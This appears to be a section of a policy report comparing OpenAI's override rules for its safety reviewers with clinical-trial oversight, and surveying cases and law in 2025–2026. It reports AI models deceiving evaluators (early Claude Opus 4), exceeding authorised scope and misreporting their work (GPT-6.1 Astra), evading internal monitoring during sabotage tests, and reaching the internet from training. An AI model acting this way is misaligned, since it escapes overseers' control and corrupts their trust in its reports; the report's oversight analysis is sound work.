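A single decision-maker makes responsibility clear. If the Safety Advisory Group could block releases, leadership could blame the group for a delay, and the group could blame leadership for providing too little time or money. The chief executive also controls the resources for safeguards, and can often solve a problem that a reviewer could only describe, whether by ordering another month of work, hiring more people or restricting a product. A trial sponsor has the final say for the same reason, to keep responsibility undivided.

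The reviewers' task is also narrower than the decision to release a model. They judge whether severe harm is likely enough to require more protection, but they do not have to weigh what users would gain. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help the people who repair them as well as those who exploit them. People may also blame reviewers for an attack, but seldom for delaying a useful product. If reviewers could veto a release, they might demand more protection even when the added safety is worth less than what users would lose, just as a monitoring committee afraid of lawsuits may stop a trial on weak evidence.

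The need for speed can also be a reason to let leadership decide. The rule against filibusters lets the chief executive release a model without the group's advice, but it also lets him halt one immediately when members are unavailable or divided. OpenAI has a fast-track procedure for urgent risks, in which the group's chair coordinates with leadership on an immediate response.

These reasons for letting leadership make the final decision are good ones when it and the reviewers broadly agree, but they are less persuasive when leadership wants to release a model that its reviewers consider unsafe. Weighing benefits against risks requires someone who takes both seriously, and the company receives much of the benefit while people outside it would suffer most of the harm. Clear responsibility also has limited value unless somebody can hold leadership to account, and the directors responsible for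 doing so may learn about the dispute only if leadership tells them. Most of the advantages would remain if leadership had to notify the board of an override and wait a few days before acting on it, with an exception for decisions to halt.

### Beside a trial sponsor

| Question | OpenAI | Clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the risk? | Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior employees | Data monitoring committee, made up of outside experts |
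| Who appoints the reviewers? | Leadership, for one-year terms | Generally the sponsor |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or someone he designates | The sponsor, or a steering committee with delegated authority |
| Who may reverse the decision? | The board | A regulator can halt the trial; an ethics board can suspend or withdraw its approval |
| Must the decision-maker explain an override in writing? | No duty to answer the reviewers; OpenAI documents why it accepts the risk | European guidance asks for a written justification; US rules concern reports of danger, not the dispute |
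| Does going ahead wait for another body? | Not for the board under the 2025 framework; its committee may have an approval right on unpublished terms | An ethics board must approve the trial before it starts; continuing against the committee's advice needs no new approval |

Trial sponsors and AI developers both make the final decision themselves, and both gain from going ahead. A sponsor wants to finish its trial and sell its drug, and an AI developer wants to release a model it has spent heavily to train. But the sponsor answers to outside bodies, while OpenAI's framework gives the power to reverse a decision to the company's own board.

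An AI developer can also resist safety objections more easily than a trial sponsor can, because of the evidence involved. A monitoring committee can point to deaths that have already occurred, while OpenAI's reviewers have to forecast a disaster that may never happen from tests of what a model could do. A chief executive can sincerely think the forecast is too pessimistic, and even a long period without a disaster would not prove him right.

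Evidence of harm makes a drug worth less, so the sponsor gains less by overriding its monitoring committee. A finding that an AI model is dangerously good at hacking may instead make the model worth more, because customers will pay for a model that understands software that well. The developer's commercial incentive to override its safety reviewers may therefore grow with the evidence of danger, so their advice needs more outside support to be binding in practice.

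## What has become of safety advice at AI developers

There seems to be no published case of OpenAI's chief executive overriding the Safety Advisory Group. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because OpenAI does not routinely publish the group's recommendations. The publicly known cases mostly involve other advisers, such as outside evaluators, product testers and a board that OpenAI once shared with Microsoft.

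### A test in India that skipped the safety board

Before OpenAI had a safety framework, it and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India that used the then unreleased GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it learned of the test. A Microsoft spokesman first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model, but the company later confirmed that it had used one and that the board had not approved the test.

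Microsoft ran the test before the board could give any advice, so nobody overrode any. The case still complicates the argument that a required approval protects the public better than a power to reverse a decision. A required approval only works if the people who need it wait for it, or if somebody notices when they don't. OpenAI's directors were poorly placed to notice. One of them learned of the lapse from an employee in a hallway, according to Keach Hagey's 2025 account in The Wall Street Journal.

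### Apollo's advice against an early Claude Opus 4

The clearest public advice against deploying a model came from Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests whether AI models deceive the people who run them. In 2025 it examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The model deceived so often when deception would help it reach its goal that Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, either publicly or internally. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model, when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025.

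Anthropic released a later version. It attributed much of the behaviour to a flaw in the early version, which followed harmful instructions too readily, and wrote that further training had largely fixed this. Anthropic followed Apollo's advice in the sense that it did not release the version Apollo objected to. But Anthropic itself judged that the fix had worked, and the system card contains no assessment by Apollo of the finished model.

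It is hard to tell how much the advice mattered. Anthropic's staff had seen similar behaviour in early versions, and few customers want a model that obeys anybody's harmful instructions, so Anthropic would probably have kept training the model anyway. It seems more likely that Anthropic agreed with the advice than that it deferred to it.

Advice this direct seems to be uncommon. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the organisation's work for developers. Its July 2026 entry on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reports no evidence that the model poses a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with. When an evaluator reports only a finding like this, the developer decides what to do about it and has no recommendation to refuse.

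### Eleven of 22 recommendations on gpt-oss

OpenAI has published one detailed count of the advice it accepted and declined. In August 2025 it released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Anyone can retrain such a model for harmful purposes, so before the release OpenAI retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and measured the result. It asked outside experts to criticise the method. They included METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and SecureBio, which works on biological threats.

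According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, experts made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11. It adopted nine of the 12 that the experts marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten. Among other changes, it added a test of laboratory troubleshooting that the model could not have seen in training and replaced an outdated virology test.

OpenAI gave its reasons for declining the remaining three urgent recommendations:

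- The experts wanted better "scaffolding" (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks) in all the tests, because it might reveal hidden abilities. OpenAI had tried this on a few tests and considered it infeasible to do for all of them before the release.
- They wanted OpenAI to drop or change a test of laboratory protocols that the model might have met in training. OpenAI kept it because few other tests cover that skill, and added the new one alongside it.
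- They wanted comparisons only with closed models that had their refusals removed, since a model that refuses to answer looks less capable than it is. OpenAI replied that its own comparison model already met this condition and that removing the refusals from other companies' closed models would take substantial retraining.

The second and third replies are reasonable. The first is weaker, because OpenAI set the release date itself and could not take the weights back if better scaffolding later revealed a dangerous ability.

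The 50% adoption rate is not comparable with the higher rate in the trials whose organisers accepted 26 of 27 proposals to change a trial's size or length. The experts were advising on how to measure the danger, not on whether to release the model, and some of their less urgent suggestions may have been minor. As for the danger itself, OpenAI reported that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model fell short of the High threshold.

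A duty to answer requires the recipient of advice to accept it or give reasons for refusing it. OpenAI had no such duty, but it came close to fulfilling one in how it handled the urgent recommendations. Outsiders can check part of OpenAI's account because METR released a summary of its own input, according to METR's progress report (METR 2025).

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI also admitted that it had been wrong to set aside its testers' doubts about an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Before the update's release in April 2025, some expert testers had said that the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked it. The model turned out to flatter people and encourage their worst impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. The testers had not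 formally asked for a delay, and the danger was far below what OpenAI's framework counts as severe. Still, they were in a similar position to a reviewer who expects a disaster but has no measurement to prove it.

### Who shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, relaying The Wall Street Journal, reports that the safety team found that the model continued with tasks without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describes a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and stopping it from giving up when a task gets hard. GPT-6.1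 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models but "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and honesty.

Neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee has a documented role in this decision. Jain spoke for the company, and the news reports do not name any body that recommended or approved shelving the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) attributes the decision only to OpenAI. The Safety Advisory Group may well have given advice. The previous model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking, and at that level OpenAI requires safeguards against a model's own unauthorised actions as well as against criminals. A model's tendency to exceed its authority would therefore fall within the group's remit. But staff could also have dropped the model before anyone prepared the reports that the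 group reviews.

OpenAI was just as unspecific when it decided to go ahead with GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, the company said it could not rule out Critical capability, citing its own tests and unnamed "expert assessments". It then delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks. On 1 September it said it believed the safeguards were now sufficient. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that the model could sometimes evade internal monitoring when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. None of the three posts mentions a recommendation, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers wanted the delay, wanted a longer one or were satisfied.

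Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra had commercial drawbacks for OpenAI. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, notes that the news came the day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic. He credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it alone and that its competitors might choose differently.

The decision is still weak evidence that safety advice binds OpenAI. An agent that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work is a worse product, so the test results reduced what OpenAI stood to gain from a release, much as deaths among patients taking torcetrapib reduced what Pfizer stood to gain from continuing. OpenAI also intends to build later versions on the same base model, so it gave up less than Pfizer did. A harder test would be whether OpenAI withholds a model whose only problem is that it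 is too capable at hacking.

### Three dismissed researchers

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to OpenAI's directors, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, asking the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and to protect internal discussion of safety. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals, and Financial Express reports both accounts.

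OpenAI's research leaders replied publicly on 9 October. They wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns and said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for that. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private.

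The researchers deny mishandling information outside established procedures or leaking to The Information, a news site, about new model designs whose reasoning is harder to monitor. Korbak had been in contact with outside evaluators during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and, according to the letter, believed company policy allowed it. Balesni's work on keeping models' reasoning readable involved talking to people outside OpenAI. The letter says he checked with his managers, removed sensitive details and had support from executives and board members.

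Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's inbox. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive email by mistake and told the executive at once.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because OpenAI has not published its investigation and the researchers have an interest in their own version. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against employees who have become inconvenient. Leadership is not publicly known to have rejected a release recommendation from any of the three, so their dismissal does not count as an override.

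The dismissals may affect the advice that leadership receives even if OpenAI's account is correct. The researchers wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak and unsure what they could discuss with outside experts. Colleagues who cannot see the evidence have to guess which conduct led to the three dismissals, and cautious ones will avoid anything similar, including contact with outside evaluators.

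### What outside assessors may see and publish

An external assessor is an organisation outside the developer that examines its models or safeguards and reports its findings. It does not risk a salary by objecting, but it depends on the developer for access, and the terms of that access also determine what it can tell the public.

Those terms were restrictive in the first half of 2026. In its June report on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) wrote that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. OpenAI did not use that right to change METR's conclusions, and both sides informally understood that OpenAI's review was for confidentiality. METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

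Between 21 July and 11 August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, tested OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. They could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received their full 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive details, and the researchers could not independently disclose that it had done so. The advice apparently led to action, but the only evidence is OpenAI's statement to the researchers that it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards. They had not verified the fixes.

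In September Anthropic pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside researchers who would work within the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. It said these also met its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that AI companies signed in September. Depending on their task, assessors may receive source code, training data, monitoring systems and partly trained versions of models, according to an OpenAI list quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The AI newsletter thezvi reproduces many of the terms.

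| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether its safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
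| METR | Looks for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, samples of its behaviour and monitoring records | Covers one training run; a broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, safety documents and approved researchers | Cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
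| Goodfire | Studies the internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo has the most explicit right to publish. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but may not request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also tell readers how a redaction affects its conclusions. These terms are a clear improvement on the summer's pilot.

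The rule on staff conversations could matter more for internal advice. Suppose an employee tells Apollo that leadership released a model against the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. If Apollo cannot confirm this from other evidence, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. Readers would then know that information was missing, but not that it concerned an override.

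Critics think these terms fall far short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack, where employees discuss their work, and that only two assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI responds that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

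Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and has set different terms for each organisation. Some control is defensible, because an assessor could take trade secrets to a competitor or reveal details that help attackers. The restriction on interviews is harder to justify by these risks, since Apollo's staff will already have seen confidential training data. The restriction mainly limits what they can learn about how OpenAI makes decisions.

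Nothing in the published descriptions of these agreements obliges OpenAI to act on a finding, answer it by a deadline or delay a release until an assessor has finished. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they would end around mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could release new models before then. As thezvi points out, none of the four organisations has the task of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Transluce may come closest, because it and OpenAI intend to hold a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, which would include information on how test results inform release decisions.

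Anthropic made the pledge first, but there seems to be no public information on what its evaluators may publish or whether it must respond to them. Some guidance comes from an earlier case in 2025, when METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work, and the review became public. As with OpenAI, a critical review could embarrass the company but could not stop a release.

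The weaknesses of these arrangements were known before any developer signed them. In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside assessments of AI companies lacked features that are standard in established industries.

### Why nobody can compute an override rate

The table sets out the cases of advice, or missing advice, about particular models.

| Case | Who advised, and what | Who decided | What happened | How it became public |
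|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | The joint safety board had not yet approved the test | Microsoft | The test went ahead | A former employee's account, which Microsoft denied and then confirmed |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers reported that the model felt off | OpenAI | Release, then withdrawal within days | OpenAI's own explanation afterwards |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Apollo advised against deploying an early version | Anthropic | Further training, then release of a later version | Anthropic's system card |
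| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Outside experts made 22 recommendations on testing | OpenAI | 11 adopted, then release | OpenAI's model card and METR's summary |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The safety team found problems; any recommendation is unpublished | OpenAI, with no person or body named | Release shelved | A newspaper report, which OpenAI confirmed |

An override rate is the number of recommendations that decision-makers rejected divided by the number they received. Neither figure is available for any AI developer, and the gpt-oss count covers only one review of a testing method.

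The five cases are also a poor sample. Developers chose to publish some of them, and they have more reason to describe advice they took than advice they refused. Others came out because a former employee spoke or because a product failed in public. An override that caused no visible harm and that nobody involved wanted to discuss would appear in neither group. The evidence on clinical trials has a similar gap, but researchers have at least surveyed the organisations that run trials and compared hundreds of published trials.

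Even a complete file of formal recommendations would omit informal advice. Not For Private Gain reports that the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in began about two months before OpenAI disclosed it, when models in training found a way onto the internet. It also reports that an OpenAI team noticed agents from separate test environments communicating with one another. To judge whether anyone ignored a warning, an outsider would need to know what that team recommended, to whom, and what the recipient would have wanted to do without the advice. Some of this may come out in court, since California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what the state's attorney general describes as 80 incidents of lost control.

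## What the law adds when an AI developer overrides its reviewers

Suppose that in December 2026 OpenAI's leadership releases the bioweapons-capable model from the earlier example to everybody, although the Safety Advisory Group advised offering it only to vetted laboratories. No US agency seems able to halt the release on its own authority, the way FDA can halt a trial with a clinical hold. California can seek a penalty if the release breaks OpenAI's published rules, the European Commission can act against the model in the European Union, and a committee of OpenAI's board can halt the release. But they would all first have to learn of the group's advice, which OpenAI does not have to publish.

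### Whether an override breaks California's law

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) took effect at the start of 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. The Act does not set a level of acceptable risk or specify who should make the release decision.

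OpenAI could therefore argue that the override does not in itself breach the Act. The Act requires OpenAI to follow its framework, and the framework leaves the final decision to leadership, so leadership followed the framework when it rejected the advice.

The second step is complicated because OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework* as the one the Act requires, while the clause on leadership's power is in the appendix to the older *Preparedness Framework*. If the newer document's reference to that appendix makes it part of the legally required framework, OpenAI can rely on the clause but must also follow the rest of the appendix, including the rules on what the Safety Advisory Group reviews. If it does not, the legally required framework does not assign the decision to anyone, and the defence still works because a company's executives normally make its decisions.

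It is also reasonable policy, because if every override broke the law, reviewers would have a veto even when leadership had good reasons to disagree. Similarly, FDA does not treat a sponsor's refusal to follow its monitoring committee's advice as a ground for a clinical hold.

However, OpenAI also states in the *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce the risk sufficiently. An override could break that promise, depending on what leadership believed and did:

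- Leadership studies the group's evidence, concludes that the risk is acceptable and records its reasons. California would struggle to prove a breach, because OpenAI gives no figure for how much remaining risk is too much.
- Leadership agrees that the risk is too high but releases the model to keep up with a competitor. This breaks the promise.
- Leadership never records why the risk is acceptable. This breaks a different commitment, since OpenAI says that it documents a justification.

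A court would probably have to infer from internal records which of these happened. The group's recommendation would be among the most useful of those records, because it would show what leadership knew when it decided.

### When rejected advice makes a statement misleading

The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages that risk, and whether it follows its framework. It defines catastrophic risk on much the same scale as the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and the model in the example could well pose such a risk.

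A large developer has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the time it releases a new model. Suppose OpenAI writes that its safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The Act excuses a misleading statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Even if the chief executive sincerely believes the statement, it is harder to call it reasonable if the company's own reviewers had written that users could easily trick the model into answering forbidden questions. The rejected advice weakens this defence much as a monitoring committee's letter weakens a trial sponsor's claim that it did not know of a danger.

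The case is less clear if OpenAI does not mention the disagreement, because the ban covers statements rather than silence. California could argue that the group's conclusion is one of the assessment results that OpenAI has to summarise in the report. OpenAI could reply that the results are its own and that the group merely advised on them. The *Frontier Governance Framework* gives this reply some support, because under it the group's recommendations only inform the company's justification. No court seems to have settled the point.

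A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from its published report. If it does, it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions years after the release.

### The first complaints about OpenAI's compliance

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, has accused OpenAI of breaking the Act several times. The complaints show how much room a developer has to interpret rules it wrote itself, though they do not involve an override.

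In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project discusses GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026 and which was the first model it rated High for hacking. The Midas Project argues that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model acting on its own in harmful ways. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the framework's wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex safety report, the same document in which it reported its compliance.

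The later complaint concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in which OpenAI sets three tiers of risk for hacking, for weapons of mass destruction and for loss of control. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tier for GPT-5.6, a preview of GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the *Preparedness Framework*, which has no separate category for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with the Act.

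This complaint looks stronger as a claim about reporting than about broken promises. OpenAI says in the newer framework that it reviews the tiers when deciding whether to accept a risk, but it does not clearly promise to publish the tier for each model. The Act does require a developer to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its framework and their results. OpenAI should therefore have summarised its findings if it assessed loss of control, and it may have failed to follow the framework if it did not.

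A developer can also change a rule that it finds inconvenient. The Act gives it 30 days to publish a material change and the reasons for it. A company could apparently amend its framework, release a model under the new text and leave the old text on its website for several weeks. OpenAI says it will present material changes to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", so the directors would at least know about them.

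### What a breach costs and who would report it

The maximum penalty under the Act is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. If releasing the model to everyone earned OpenAI $100 million more than a restricted release, OpenAI would keep $95 million of that even after paying the maximum penalty for five violations. The Act also does not authorise any official to halt or reverse the release.

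The law also does not require OpenAI to tell the state that leadership rejected its reviewers' advice. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But such an incident generally means something has already gone wrong, such as a loss of control that injures someone or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, but these are confidential and need not mention a dispute.

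The attorney general would therefore most likely hear about the override from an employee. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include most members of the Safety Advisory Group. They may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They do not have to show that the override was illegal, which is important because it may well have been legal.

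The protection for employees who report is fairly strong on paper. If an employee shows that protected reporting contributed to a dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can temporarily block the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would deter colleagues from speaking up. Monitoring committee members have no comparable assurance when their contracts with a sponsor bind them to confidentiality.

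But the protection depends on whom the employee tells. The Act covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but not to journalists or outside evaluators. An employee who tells METR that leadership rejected the group's advice would need to rely on another law, such as California's general whistleblower statute.

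Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company. The company must update an employee who files a report each month on its investigation. It must also share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. OpenAI's directors could learn of the override without relying on the chief executive to tell them, but if an employee reported it just after a quarterly update, the directors might not hear for almost three months.

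Federal law could weaken all of this. The California Legislature wrote the Act so that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. In the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta says he has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI.

### What the European Commission can do

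The European Union's AI Act gives the Commission much stronger powers over general-purpose models, which it has been able to use since 2 August 2026. It may demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

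Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which allows a provider to go ahead with a model only if the provider itself determines that the risks are acceptable. The Code does not give internal reviewers a veto, so OpenAI could use the same defence as in California, that its leadership found the risk acceptable.

The Code does require the provider to give the Commission's AI Office a fuller explanation, in a report on the model that justifies accepting the risks, describes how the provider decided to proceed, and states whether outside advice informed that decision. OpenAI would find it hard to describe the release in the example honestly without mentioning that its reviewers wanted a narrower one. However, the Code does not expressly require providers to report internal dissent, so a carefully written report might leave it out.

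Under the Code, providers should also assign clear responsibility for these risks throughout the organisation. OpenAI names OpenAI Ireland as the provider of its models in the EU, so that company's directors may have to answer for a release that the parent company's leadership decided on. They have good reason to ask for the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, but OpenAI does not state in the framework that they receive them.

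OpenAI also promises to revise its report to the EU if it has reasonable grounds to think that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds, for instance after a serious incident. If criminals began using the model as the reviewers had predicted, OpenAI would have to reconsider that justification.

In most cases, the Commission would still act after the release. An evaluation takes time, and the Commission may first open a dialogue with the provider. A restriction would apply only in the EU. These powers are only a few months old, so it is unclear how readily the Commission would use them against a popular product.

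### The committee that can halt a release

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware both obtained conditions. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) mentions concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Delaware's attorney general gave more detail about the Safety and Security Committee, which can require OpenAI to add safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.

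This power would be valuable in the example because the committee could halt the release even if leadership showed that it complied with the framework, which is OpenAI's best defence. The committee would not have to prove a violation or wait for a court. No other body in the United States seems to have such direct power over the release of an AI model.

Delaware said the committee can halt a release, but did not say OpenAI must wait for its approval. The committee therefore still has to learn of the dispute in time to act. The attorneys general could presumably object if OpenAI abolished the committee or took away its power, but they probably could not do anything if the committee kept its power and never used it.

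These conditions also apply only to OpenAI. The attorneys general could demand them because a charity controlled the company and wanted to change its structure. They had no similar grounds to demand conditions from Google or Meta, so we can infer little from the OpenAI case about what would happen if those companies overrode their reviewers.

### New York, audit laws and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it would not apply to a release in December 2026. The act will require large developers in New York to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An override would raise much the same questions in New York as in California.

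The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 went further. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a test that resembles the FDA's ground for a clinical hold. A release could have been illegal even if the developer's leadership had carefully followed its own framework. The version the governor negotiated is closer to California's law and appears to drop the prohibition.

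Illinois's audit law and the laws on AI auditors that California adopted in 2026 concern who checks a developer's work. An auditor who can read the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations might discover an override that no official would otherwise see. But an auditor who only has to check whether the developer followed its own framework could find the override and still report full compliance. An audit may also come months after the release.

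The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company, all of which could help somebody notice an override. But the accord is nonbinding, as NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) points out, so the government cannot enforce it in court. A company that ignored its auditor would mainly risk embarrassment and the White House's displeasure. The accord might still matter indirectly, because a state could sue a company for misleading customers if it falsely told them that it followed the accord.

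### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 against OpenAI relies on older and broader laws. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's two claims are that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance. In California, unfair competition includes unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A public nuisance is a harm to a considerable number of people.

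The first claim could easily cover an override. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, but broke its internal policies and proceeded despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. A written recommendation that leadership rejected would be the kind of evidence the state needs to prove such a claim. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

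The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend mostly on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of the 80 or so incidents as one violation, the total would be about $400,000. If it counted a misleading assurance to each of a million customers as a separate violation, the total would be $5 billion.

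California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and it wants an injunction, which is a court order to stop the conduct. An injunction is the closest thing to a clinical hold that a US state can now get against an AI developer. But FDA can impose a hold by telephone, while a state has to persuade a judge. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face. In a more urgent case, a state could ask for an emergency order, but it would need evidence at once, and the best evidence might be a recommendation it had never seen.

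The investigation shows how hard such evidence is to get. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. That list includes no internal safety advice. California also accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state's account is right, even an investigator with legal powers could wait months to learn what the reviewers recommended.

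### Injured people and investors

At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT harms children, gives dangerous medical advice and has coached people to kill themselves, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In such cases, a court can examine what the chatbot wrote to an identifiable person. If OpenAI's reviewers had warned of such harm before release, the warning could help show that the company knew of the danger.

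Victims of a biological attack would have a harder case to prove. They would have to show that the attacker used the model, that it contributed something the attacker could not easily have found elsewhere, and that OpenAI should be liable for another person's crime. The rejected advice would show that OpenAI could foresee the crime, but it would not prove that the attacker needed the model. Patients who took Vioxx also had trouble proving causation, but they could compare their rate of heart attacks with that of people on a placebo.

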